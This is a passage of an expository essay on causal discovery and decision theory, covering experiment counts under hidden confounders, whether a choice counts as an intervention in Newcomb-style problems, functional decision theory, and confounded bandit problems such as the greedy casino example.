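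The argument also assumes that nothing favours balanced parameters, which is doubtful for systems shaped by design, selection or training. A thermostat makes the temperature inside nearly independent of the temperature outside, because the heating offsets the cold. Likewise, if training penalises a system whenever its average output changes with x, the penalty can fall because increases in some cases offset decreases in others, and the direct effect could remain large in individual cases. The measure-zero result is therefore no evidence that such cancellations are rare in trained systems, though this doesn't show that they are common. Eberhardt makes a similar point about feedback, which can make violations of faithfulness more plausible than the theorem suggests.

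### How many experiments are enough

Even if researchers assume faithfulness after every intervention, hidden common causes mean they need many more experiments to find out which variables directly affect which. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) gives the number needed when there are no hidden common causes. In that case, an experiment that sets exactly one variable in a pair tests for an arrow from that variable to the other. An experiment that sets neither shows whether there is an arrow in either direction, and an experiment that sets both reveals nothing about the pair. A researcher can therefore settle each pair by testing both directions, or by testing one direction and whether there is an arrow at all.

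Setting half the variables at a time reduces the number of experiments she needs. With eight variables, she can number them from 0 to 7 in binary and run three experiments, each setting the variables that have a 1 in a particular digit. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment sets one variable and not the other, which tests the direction of any arrow between them. A round of data collected without intervening then shows which pairs have an arrow. Four rounds of data are enough, compared with seven experiments if she sets one variable at a time.

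If each experiment can set at most k variables, with k less than half of N, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number of experiments required in the worst case as (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k). *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) later proved a more general lower bound of N/2k, which also applies to strategies that choose experiments partly at random.

Without causal sufficiency, these shortcuts no longer work. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, explains why with the triangle and the chain, this time without specifying the probabilities. If an experimenter sets only x, z depends on x in both graphs, because x affects z through y. Comparing cases with the same y does not help, because y is a collider, like homework in the school example. If she sets only y, the hidden cause u still connects x and z. She can isolate the direct arrow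 from x to z only by setting x and y together.

For N variables with a hidden common cause for each pair, he proves that tests of independence may require N experiments, including one that sets all the variables but one. N experiments that each leave out a different variable are also sufficient, as long as faithfulness holds in each of them. The table compares the worst cases:

| Hidden common causes | Variables set at once | Rounds of data needed | With 16 variables |
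|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | N − 1 | 15 |
| None | At most k | (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k) | 7, if k = 4 |
| None | Any number | log₂(N) + 1 | 5 |
| Possible for every pair | Up to N − 1 | N | 16 |

More sensitive statistics do not always make up for missing experiments. The same article gives a faithful triangle and a faithful chain that have identical distributions under observation and under every experiment on a single variable. They differ only when the experimenter sets x to 0 and y to 1 together, which makes z = 1 with probability 0.7775 in the triangle and 0.80 in the chain. Eberhardt does not know how common such pairs are and thinks they may be quite rare in practice.

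An assumption about the form of the effects can replace the extra experiments. If all effects are linear, experiments on one variable at a time identify the whole graph, even with hidden common causes and without faithfulness. Suppose the variables are standardised, and an experimenter sets x and finds a correlation of 0.5 with y. In a separate experiment, she sets y and finds a correlation of 0.4 with z. The route through y then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the correlation between x and z when she sets x. If that correlation is 0.5, the remaining 0.3 must come from a direct arrow from x to z. This subtraction does not generally work when effects depend on one another, as in the table of triangle probabilities.

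Total effects take far fewer experiments to find than direct ones. Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents*, use about 2 log₂(N) experiments to find which of N variables influence which others, directly or indirectly, even with hidden common causes. For each pair, one experiment sets the first variable but not the second, and another does the reverse. This is enough because any variable that still depends on the one that was set must be an effect of it.

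Finding the direct arrows is harder. With causal sufficiency, the number of experiments required grows only with the logarithm of the number of colours needed to colour the graph so that no two connected variables match. A chain needs two colours, however long it is. But Addanki and colleagues prove that when hidden common causes are possible, some graphs require a number of experiments proportional to N under any plan fixed in advance. *Intervention Efficient Algorithms for Approximate Learning of Causal Graphs* (2020) notes that existing designs also often set a number of variables proportional to N in a single experiment.

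Feedback further increases the experimentation needed. Even without hidden common causes, a researcher studying a group of variables that all influence one another may need as many experiments as there are variables in the group, including at least one that sets all but one of them. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, prove that hidden common causes can increase both the number of experiments needed and the number of variables an experiment must set. In one class of graphs, tests of independence cannot reveal a particular arrow into a variable S unless some experiment sets every parent of S and leaves S free.

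### What exhaustive probing can reveal

Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, determine what researchers with unlimited resources could learn about graphs that have no loops and whose measured variables occur in a known order in time. The most informative procedure they consider records the value each variable takes naturally and then sets it to a value the experimenter chooses. In a drug trial, for example, doctors would first ask patients whether they would have taken the drug, and then assign them the drug or a placebo.

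Experiments on the measured variables can identify a causal structure only up to its marginalised graph, or mDAG. The mDAG records which measured variables influence others directly, with no other measured variable in between, and which groups of measured variables share a hidden common cause. It leaves out everything else about the hidden variables. For instance, researchers cannot learn whether the influence of one measured variable on another passes through an unmeasured intermediate step. If one hidden cause affects three measured variables, they also cannot learn whether a second hidden cause affects just two of them.

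Two structures with different mDAGs can always be distinguished in principle. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that researchers need only observe or set each variable in any one experiment, not both, provided they try every combination. Setting each variable to a single value is enough, as when an experimenter may ask people to stop smoking but not to start. With three measured variables, there are 72 distinguishable structures. Observation alone separates these into only 15 classes, according to Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*.

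The triangle and the chain have different mDAGs, which is consistent with Eberhardt's example because Ansanelli and colleagues call two structures distinguishable if one can produce some set of results that the other cannot. The triangle can produce results that rule out the chain, but not the reverse, because a triangle whose extra arrow has no effect can reproduce any chain's results. Eberhardt's example shows that a triangle can sometimes do so even when the arrow has an effect. His two models agree even under the most informative procedure, since the natural value of y gives the experimenter no information about v once she has set x to 1. Researchers can therefore prove by experiment that a direct arrow exists, but to conclude that there is none, they have to assume faithfulness or something else that rules out arrows whose effects the experiments cannot detect.

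These results do not cover edge interventions, which can send different values of a variable to different effects. An edge intervention would distinguish Eberhardt's models. For example, an experimenter could make y respond as if x were 0 and z respond as if x were 1. Among cases with y = 1, v = 1 would then be more common than usual, and z would equal 1 with probability 0.775 in the triangle and 0.80 in the chain. This requires separate access to each route by which x has its effects, which may be possible in a computer program but is not in a drug trial.

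## Whether an agent's own choice counts as an intervention

In the experiments described so far, someone outside the system set X. An agent can also set X by choosing it, and her choice may have causes she doesn't know about. If one of these hidden causes also affects something she cares about, she could treat her choice either like an observed value of X, which is evidence about the hidden cause, or like a value set by an experimenter, which is not. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the late 1960s, and the two answers lead to rival accounts of rational choice.

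### The smoking case

Suppose that smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two are correlated only because a gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer:

smoking ← gene → cancer

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern calls this situation "Big Tobacco's Dream". Someone who would enjoy smoking is wondering whether to start, and she doesn't know whether she has the gene.

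*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives numbers for a version of the case with a lesion in place of the gene. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The probability of cancer is 99% for people with the condition and 1% for everyone else. To complete the example, suppose that half of all people have the gene, and that 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of those without it.

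Evidential decision theorists think she should choose the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. She works out the conditional expected utility of each act:

EU(act) = the sum, over each possible state, of P(state | act) × V(act, state)

Here V is the value of performing the act in a given state, and the states are cancer and no cancer. Since 80% of smokers have the gene, the probability of cancer is 0.794 if she smokes and 0.206 if she doesn't. The expected utility is $207,000 for smoking and $794,000 for refraining, so she should refrain.

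Causal decision theorists object that refraining does nothing to prevent cancer. In their view she should consider only what her act would bring about, which they can express by replacing conditioning with a hard intervention:

EU(act) = the sum, over each possible state, of P(state | do(act)) × V(act, state)

The probability of cancer is now 0.5 for both acts, the same as in the whole population. Smoking has an expected value of $501,000 and refraining has one of $500,000, so she should smoke.

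Causal decision theory is older than the do-operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker suggested using the probability that a state would hold if the agent performed the act, instead of the probability of the state given the act.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that began the dispute, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor who has predicted such choices with 99% accuracy has already predicted what the agent will do. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

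| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an evidential decision theorist, taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A causal decision theorist points out that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability that the box is full.

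The agent's choice does not influence the prediction, and the prediction does not influence her choice. They are correlated because both depend on what sort of person she is:

prediction ← disposition → choice

This graph has the same structure as the barometer graph, with the agent's choice in place of the barometer reading. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about its causes, just as a barometer reading is evidence about air pressure. A causal decision theorist treats the choice as an intervention, like moving the barometer's needle by hand, which gives no evidence about the pressure.

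In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Evidential decision theorists think this shows that taking one box is rational. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem is unusual because the predictor rewards irrational people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also accept that before the prediction it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while maintaining that it is irrational to act on that disposition once the boxes are in place.

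Some philosophers think an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes as well. Their argument, known as the tickle defence, is that if the predictor relied on the agent's inclination, and the agent has already noticed that inclination, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The argument does not cover a case Stern imagines in *The Chances of Choices*, in which the predictor also takes into account whether people follow through on their inclinations.

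### Glymour and Meek's proposal

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of this debate is misplaced. They thought the two camps could agree on what makes a choice rational and disagree only about what kind of event a choice is. As Stern reconstructs it, the argument goes like this:

1. A rational agent chooses the option with the highest conditional expected utility. The evidential formula is therefore right for everyone.
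2. To use the formula, she has to condition on her option. This could be the act itself, such as smoking, or an intervention to perform the act.
3. An intervention is an extra cause of the act. Nothing else in the graph influences it, and it fixes the act whatever the act's other causes are doing.
4. By the causal Markov condition, the intervention is independent of everything that the act does not influence.
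5. An agent who conditions on an intervention therefore follows the causal decision theorist's advice, and an agent who conditions on the act follows the evidential decision theorist's.

The fourth step is easiest to see in the smoking case, once the graph includes the intervention:

intervention → smoking ← gene → cancer

The only path from the intervention to the gene runs through smoking. Smoking is a collider, so it blocks the path as long as the agent has not conditioned on it. An intervention to smoke leaves the probabilities of the gene and of cancer at 0.5 each. They don't change if she later observes that she smoked, because the intervention had already guaranteed that she would. If she conditions on smoking without knowing what caused it, the probability of the gene rises to 0.8.

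The proposal appeals to people who find the evidential formula obvious but think it absurd to give up smoking because of a gene. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Glymour and Meek describe only what follows if agents see themselves as intervening, and take no position on whether agents should.

In Newcomb's problem, it is hard to believe that the agent's choice is an intervention. If it were, it would be independent of the prediction, and the predictor could not foresee it. But the predictor has correctly predicted the choices of 99% of people, and the agent has no reason to think she is an exception.

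Stern describes a possible reply, which is that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then ask what would be best if she were intervening, even though she is fairly sure that she isn't. The reply is consistent, but to follow it she would have to stake a million dollars on a possibility she considers remote.

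She might instead be partly confident that she is intervening. The simplest approach is to average the two cases. If her confidence is the same whichever option she considers, taking one box has the higher expected payoff unless she is about 99.9% sure that she is intervening, because even a small chance of having been predicted matters when a million dollars depends on it. Stern argues that the most natural way of extending Glymour and Meek's framework to partial confidence fails. He also points out that their advice does not distinguish between different ways of failing to intervene.

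### Whether there is an intervention to condition on

Schwarz raises a more basic difficulty in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. The agent can condition on an intervention only if the intervention is an event distinct from the act, and some versions of Newcomb's problem contain no such event.

Suppose the agent's disposition completely determines her choice. The predictor still makes occasional mistakes because she has only imperfect evidence about the disposition:

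prediction ← evidence ← disposition → choice

All the uncertainty is on the predictor's side of the graph. Only the disposition affects the choice, so no further cause could break the link between them. The agent still has a decision to make in the ordinary sense, because she has two options, she can think about them, and what she does depends on what she wants. Schwarz observes that almost nobody thinks robots have a kind of freedom that escapes prior causes, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program robots.

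In other versions, something does break the link, but the agent does not control it. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her reach for one box, whatever her disposition. These fluctuations fit the technical definition of an intervention because they are independent of the disposition and fix the act. But they do not respond to her beliefs or desires, so if she conditions on an intervention to take one box, she is working out how good it would be to have a muscle spasm.

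One way to avoid both difficulties is to use Pearl's do-operator as the causal formula above does. The agent then needs no event that sets her choice. She deletes the arrow from the disposition to the choice in her model and calculates what follows. Stern points out that this abandons Glymour and Meek's first premise, because P(state | do(act)) looks like a conditional probability but is not one. The two camps would again disagree about the right formula. (Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, defends the opposite view, that probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.)

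Glymour and Meek's own definition has a similar problem. Their intervention variable has one value for leaving the act alone and others for setting it, and they assume that it actually has the first value. Setting the act then has probability zero, as Stern notes, so probabilities conditional on setting it are undefined under the ordinary definition.

### Uncertainty about the causal model

Even if interventions exist and the agent controls them, she may find her intervention correlated with an outcome it cannot affect. The Markov condition concerns the objective probabilities in a causal model, but an agent who is unsure which model is correct has to combine several models.

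Schwarz, developing an objection of Stern's, gives an example with two models. They have the same graph, in which the agent's intervention has no influence on the outcome, and in each model the two are independent. The models differ only in their probabilities:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's credence in the model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that she intervenes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the outcome | 0.9 | 0.1 |
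| Her credence in the model if she intervenes | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Before taking her own intervention into account, her credence in the outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. An intervention is nine times as probable in model 1 as in model 2, so if she conditions on it, her credence in model 1 rises to 0.9. Her credence in the outcome becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the outcome is desirable, Glymour and Meek's rule gives the agent a strong reason to intervene. But she is certain that intervening won't help, since it doesn't help in either model.

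The arithmetic is the same as in Yule's pooled records of parents and children, except that here the graph leaves out nothing in the world. The agent's uncertainty about which model is right connects the two variables in her beliefs, and adding more physical causes to the graph would not remove that connection.

Stern argues that such beliefs are reasonable. Suppose there are two meteorologists, one of whom has the chances right. The pessimist gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, while the optimist gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts them equally should be 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, she should trust the pessimist more, and her confidence should rise to about 67%. She can do this without believing that either event affects the other or that the two have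 a common cause.

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu propose keeping the candidate models separate instead of averaging them, which would preserve independence within each model. Stern accepts that this is sometimes allowed, but he thinks averaging is also reasonable when the agent has definite credences in the models, as she does here.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposes changing the formula instead. The agent works out the expected utility of each act separately in each causal model, then averages the results using the credences she had before considering the act:

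EU(act) = the sum, over each model K, of Cr(K) × the sum, over each outcome, of Cr(outcome | do(act), K) × V(outcome)

In the example, both models keep their weight of 0.5 whatever the agent does. The outcome has probability 0.5 whether or not she intervenes, so she no longer has a spurious reason to intervene.

Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms had already defined expected utility as an average of this kind, using hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts instead of causal models. Schwarz argues that once Stern has adopted their approach, he no longer needs interventions. In Newcomb's problem, there can be two hypotheses, one on which the opaque box is full and one on which it is empty. Conditioning on the act cannot change the box's contents within either hypothesis, and the agent's credences in the hypotheses stay fixed. Taking both boxes is therefore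 worth $1,000 more, even if she conditions on the ordinary act rather than on an intervention. This version also avoids the problems with missing interventions and muscle spasms.

Schwarz partly withdrew this argument after a conversation with Stern. *IDT again* explains that a causal model in which the box is certainly full conflicts with the minimality condition, a standard assumption that removing any arrow from a causal graph would violate the Markov condition. If the box is certain to be full, its contents do not vary with the prediction, so the arrow between them is superfluous. An agent who knows the predictor's success rate would then have to use a single model in which the contents are uncertain, and within that model she should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's theory may recommend acting on a merely evidential correlation.

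That conclusion depends on treating do(act) as an event that could happen. If do(act) instead means deleting an arrow from the model, Stern's formula ranks taking both boxes higher in a single model too, because the deletion makes the contents of the box independent of the act. The agent would still need a justification for deleting an arrow she believes is there. An outside experimenter has one because she has replaced the usual causes of X with a coin flip.

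Stern has since suggested that the agent might be justified because a choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance beforehand. In Schwarz's example, the probability of intervening would then be 0.5 in both models, so intervening would not be evidence for either model, and the agent's credence in the outcome would stay at 0.5. A weaker condition, that the agent knows the chances of her options, would have the same effect in this example. Equal chances would make a genuine choice resemble the coin flip in a randomised trial, but real choices are shaped by upbringing and personality and rarely resemble one. Stern acknowledges that the equal-chance condition may be naive, and says that if it is false, this could be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory.

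### Evidence about the agent's own choice

In the graph of the smoking case, the intervention is independent of the gene only if the agent does not already know whether she will smoke. Suppose a reliable oracle tells her that she will. She has now conditioned on smoking, which is a collider, so the intervention and the gene are no longer independent. If she smokes because she intervened, the probability that she has the gene is 0.5, and if she smokes in the usual way, it is 0.8. Intervening is now evidence that she lacks the gene, although it does not change whether she has it.

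Evidence about an effect of the choice can have the same consequence. Stern calls choices made with such evidence exotic, and not all of them cause trouble. Suppose that smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells the agent that her lungs will turn black:

intervention → smoking → black lungs → cancer

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) defends and extends Glymour and Meek's proposal for cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. As Stern explains it, Hitchcock first supposes the intervention and then conditions on the evidence. Given that an agent's lungs will be black, smoking makes no difference to her probability of cancer, so she may as well enjoy it. Many people find this answer intuitive, but it is awkward for a causal decision theorist who cares only about objective causal influence, because smoking still causes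 cancer in the example.

Hitchcock applies the same method to a puzzle by the philosopher Andy Egan. Someone with a time machine could send fire engines to the Library of Alexandria or go back to rescue a single book. She knows from history that the library burned down. Hitchcock's model has three outcomes, in which no books, one book or all the books survive. The time traveller's evidence rules out that all the books survived, but not that one did.

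Stern shows that a small change to the smoking example defeats this method. Suppose there is also a gene that blackens people's lungs and makes them less susceptible to cancer:

smoking → black lungs ← gene → cancer, with black lungs → cancer

The oracle's news is now about a collider. If the agent abstains and her lungs turn black anyway, she probably has the protective gene. Abstaining is therefore evidence that she will avoid cancer, so Hitchcock's method gives her a reason to abstain. But her choice does not affect the gene, and the only harm smoking can do is blacken her lungs, which will happen anyway.

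Another of Stern's examples, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, makes the mistake more obvious. A burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random and break down the door if necessary. An infallible crystal ball shows the agent that her own door will be down in the morning. If she leaves the door alone, the burglar probably chose her house. If she kicks it down herself, the probability that he chose her house falls back to 1 in 1,000. An agent who treats the kick as an intervention and conditions on what she saw will kick down her own door to avoid a burglary, even though the kick doesn't affect which house the burglar chooses.

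Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as the result of an intervention too. The agent supposes that something independent of both her and the burglar will bring down the door. This deletes the arrows into the collider, so kicking the door no longer appears to protect her. But she learned only that the door would be down, not why, so following Stern's rule means departing from ordinary conditioning on her evidence. He defends the rule with an idea he finds in the work of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that a genuine choice must be independent of anything the agent already regards as settled. He also grants that the need for such a rule may count against causal decision theory.

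These cases have some practical relevance. Stern describes a person who learns from a medical test that her lungs are already black and then uses a published statistical model to decide whether to smoke. The model has a variable for the later state of her lungs but none for their present state. If she enters her test result as the value of that variable, she conditions on an effect of her future choice and may find a spurious reason not to smoke.

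### Two copies of one program

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's act in place of the prediction. In the version discussed by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the players are two agents running identical source code. They know that they will do the same thing, but neither can find out what that is except by deciding. Their program is a common cause of both acts:

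agent's act ← program → copy's act

A causal decision theorist treats her choice as an intervention on her act. In her causal graph, this deletes the arrow from the program to her act and leaves the copy's act unchanged. Defecting then earns $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. Telling her about the shared program does not change her decision. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that even if her graph includes the shared decision function, intervening on her act cuts the connection to it.

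An evidential decision theorist conditions on her act. If she cooperates, so does the copy, and each gets $1,000,000. If she defects, each gets $1,000, so she cooperates. The resemblance doesn't have to be perfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, and judges that cooperating still seems prudent. With the payoffs above, cooperating would have a conditional expected utility of $900,000 and defecting $101,000. The two would be equal if the players acted alike 50.05% of the time.

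To use the evidential formula, the agent needs to know how strongly the acts are correlated. This is hard to know in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the common causes could be almost anything. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) mentions that both players might have studied decision theory at college or received the same briefing before the game.

Functional decision theorists, following Yudkowsky and Soares, have the agent think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function. She asks which output of that function would have the best results. Since the copy computes the same function, she supposes that both acts change together, and she cooperates. In the notation of MacDermott and colleagues, she intervenes on her decision rule instead of her act:

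EU(rule) = the sum, over each possible state, of P(state | do(rule)) × V(state)

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two ways of intervening on a rule. The first changes the physical result of compiling the agent's own code, and the second changes how that code compiles wherever it exists. Under the first, the other copy is unaffected, so choosing a rule leads to defection just as choosing an act does. The functional decision theorist needs the second, which MacDermott and colleagues call a logical intervention to distinguish it from Pearl's physical kind.

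Functional and evidential decision theorists both cooperate with a copy, but they disagree about smoking:

| | Smoking case | Newcomb's problem | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Smoke | Take both boxes | Defect |
| Evidential | Refrain | Take one box | Cooperate |
| Functional | Smoke | Take one box | Cooperate |

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by saying that a good predictor must represent the agent's reasoning in some way, so the prediction depends on a copy of her decision function, whereas a gene contains no such copy. In support, they argue that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box before the prediction if she could, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because this would not improve her chance of avoiding cancer. In the graph of Newcomb's problem, an early commitment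 intervenes on the disposition, which is the common cause, and so changes the prediction.

An experiment can't settle which of the three is right about the copies. Forcing one copy to defect would show only that its act does not physically influence the other's, which all three accept. To learn how well one copy's unforced act predicts the other's, a researcher would have to observe pairs of copies without interfering. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an evidential decision theorist needs only observations of similar agents. A causal decision theorist needs a randomised trial in which the researcher assigns the acts from outside, so that no predictor could have anticipated them.

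No comparable procedure exists for functional decision theory. If a program cooperates on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, and supposing that it defects is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They consider this a technical problem, since mathematicians reason successfully about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. MacDermott and colleagues think the problem is that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the results of a logical intervention from observation and experiment. They suggest that an agent could instead condition on her decision rule. This requires only ordinary probabilities, and it seems to give different advice from logical intervention only in cases whose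 definition philosophers question, such as the smoking case.

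## What an agent's inclination reveals about a hidden cause

An agent who notices her inclination before she acts can draw on both evidential and causal decision theory. She can treat the inclination as evidence about the hidden causes of her choice, and the act as an intervention. The inclination is an effect of those causes, so it is evidence about them even if she then does something else. Most randomised experiments discard this evidence. Assigning the act by coin flip removes confounding, but the experimenter then averages over people with different inclinations, for whom the same act may have very different results.

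### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), describe a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half of the time, independently of who is playing. Sober gamblers prefer M1 when the lights are off and M2 when they blink, and drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers don't know that these two factors drive their choices. The casino does, and it has fitted the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness, so it can set a different chance of winning for each situation:

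| Situation (each 25% of cases) | Gambler's inclination | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination always end up at the worse machine. Those who choose M1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, so they win

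0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

of the time, and the same sum gives 0.15 for those who choose M2.

The law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. To check this, state inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor and assign each of them a machine at random. All four situations are now equally common at each machine, so the chance of winning on M1 is

(0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

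The win rate in the inspectors' experiment is also 0.30 on M2, so the casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only half as often as the law requires. The experiment correctly measures how often players win when their inclinations play no part in the choice of machine.

Now suppose a gambler notices that she is about to play M1 and plays M2 instead. She is still either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and in those situations M2 pays 0.50 and 0.40. Her chance of winning is therefore

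0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.45

A gambler who is drawn to M2 but plays M1 has the same chance of winning. She wins three times as often as a gambler who follows her own inclination, without learning that drunkenness or the lights affect the odds.

| | Plays M1 | Plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Inclined to M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Assigned at random, inclination ignored | 0.30 | 0.30 |

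The two machines look equally good both in the observations on the casino floor and in the inspectors' experiment. The difference between 0.15 and 0.30 shows that something influences both the choice of machine and the payout, but a gambler can't tell from this difference which machine to play.

### The payout of one act given an inclination to another

To choose well, the gambler needs the expected payout of each act among people with her inclination:

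E(Y_a | X = x)

Here Y_a is the payout she would get if she performed act a, and X = x means that she would naturally choose x. Bareinboim and colleagues propose that she pick the act for which this quantity is highest, a rule they call the regret decision criterion. If the inclination appears in the graph as a separate variable I, the same quantity is E(Y | do(X=a), I=x). She conditions on her inclination and intervenes on her act:

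inclination ← drunkenness and lights → payout ← act

In ordinary play, an arrow also runs from the inclination to the act, and the intervention removes that arrow. The inclination remains an effect of the hidden causes, like the variable W in the earlier coin example, which still predicted Y after an experimenter had set X.

When a and x differ, the quantity is counterfactual, because it concerns an act that the person would not have performed if left alone. An experiment can measure it directly, although statisticians have often assumed that none could. Once a gambler has played M1, nobody can go back and see how she would have done on M2. But an experimenter can stop each gambler just before she plays, record which machine she was heading for, and then assign one at random. The results of those who were heading for M1 but were assigned M2 show how gamblers inclined towards M1 do on M2.

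With only two acts, a researcher can calculate it without stopping anyone. The result of a randomised experiment is an average over people with different inclinations. Half of the gamblers are inclined to each machine, so for M1

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E(Y_M1 | X = M2)

and the unknown term must be 0.45. The inspectors' report and a record of ordinary play would together have been enough to work out the best strategy.

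Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, extend the casino to four machines. This shortcut no longer works because the averaging equation for each machine has three unknown terms. Each combination of drunkenness and lights now draws gamblers to a different machine, which pays out 20% of the time, while the other three pay out 30%, 50% and 60%. Under random assignment, every machine pays out 40% of the time. A gambler who knows which machine to switch to can win 60% of the time, but one who only avoids her first choice and picks among the others at random wins about 47%. Forney and colleagues prove that an agent can still estimate every term, however many acts there are, by noting its inclination each time and then trying different acts.

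This works only if she can identify her inclination. Forney and colleagues define it as what her usual decision process produces from all the factors acting on it, before anyone intervenes. In their simulations, a fixed formula computes it from drunkenness and lights. If a person has learned to distrust her first impulse, second thoughts may have become part of her usual process, and it is less clear whether she should record the impulse or the second thought.

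### Learning from inclinations

A gambler who starts without these figures has to learn them while she plays. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A common solution is Thompson sampling. For each machine, the program draws a win rate at random from those that are plausible given the machine's wins and losses so far, then plays the machine with the highest draw. Draws for a machine with a short record vary widely, so the program keeps trying it until the evidence is clear. In the greedy casino, ordinary Thompson sampling does no better than choosing by coin flip, because it estimates each machine's payout under intervention, which is 0.30 for both.

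Bareinboim and colleagues modify the procedure as follows:

1. The program keeps a separate record for each combination of inclination and machine. Before the first play, it fills in the combinations where the two agree, using observations of ordinary gamblers.
2. On each turn it notes the inclination and compares the estimated payout of following it with that of acting against it.
3. It draws a win rate for each machine from the records for that inclination. It then multiplies the draw for the machine that looks worse by 1 minus the difference between the two estimates. With estimates of 0.15 and 0.45, for example, it multiplies by 0.7.
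4. It plays the machine with the higher result and updates the record for that combination.

They tested this on the greedy casino and on a second casino, where M1 has the higher win rate in observational data but M2 has the higher win rate in an experiment. Gamblers in the second casino who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, but when machines are assigned at random, they win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2. The best strategy is again to act against one's inclination, which raises the chance of winning from 40% to 60% for people drawn to M1 and from 15% to 30% for people drawn to M2.

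The table gives each program's average regret over 1,000 plays, meaning how many wins it fell short of a player who knows the hidden factors and always picks the better machine:

| Program | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Inclination used as context, without the observations | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Modified version, with the observations | 0.94 | 4.71 |

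The first figure is close to what the payout table predicts, since winning 30% of the time instead of 45% means 150 fewer wins in 1,000 plays. Most of the improvement came from taking the inclination into account, and the rest came from the observations of other gamblers and the extra weighting.

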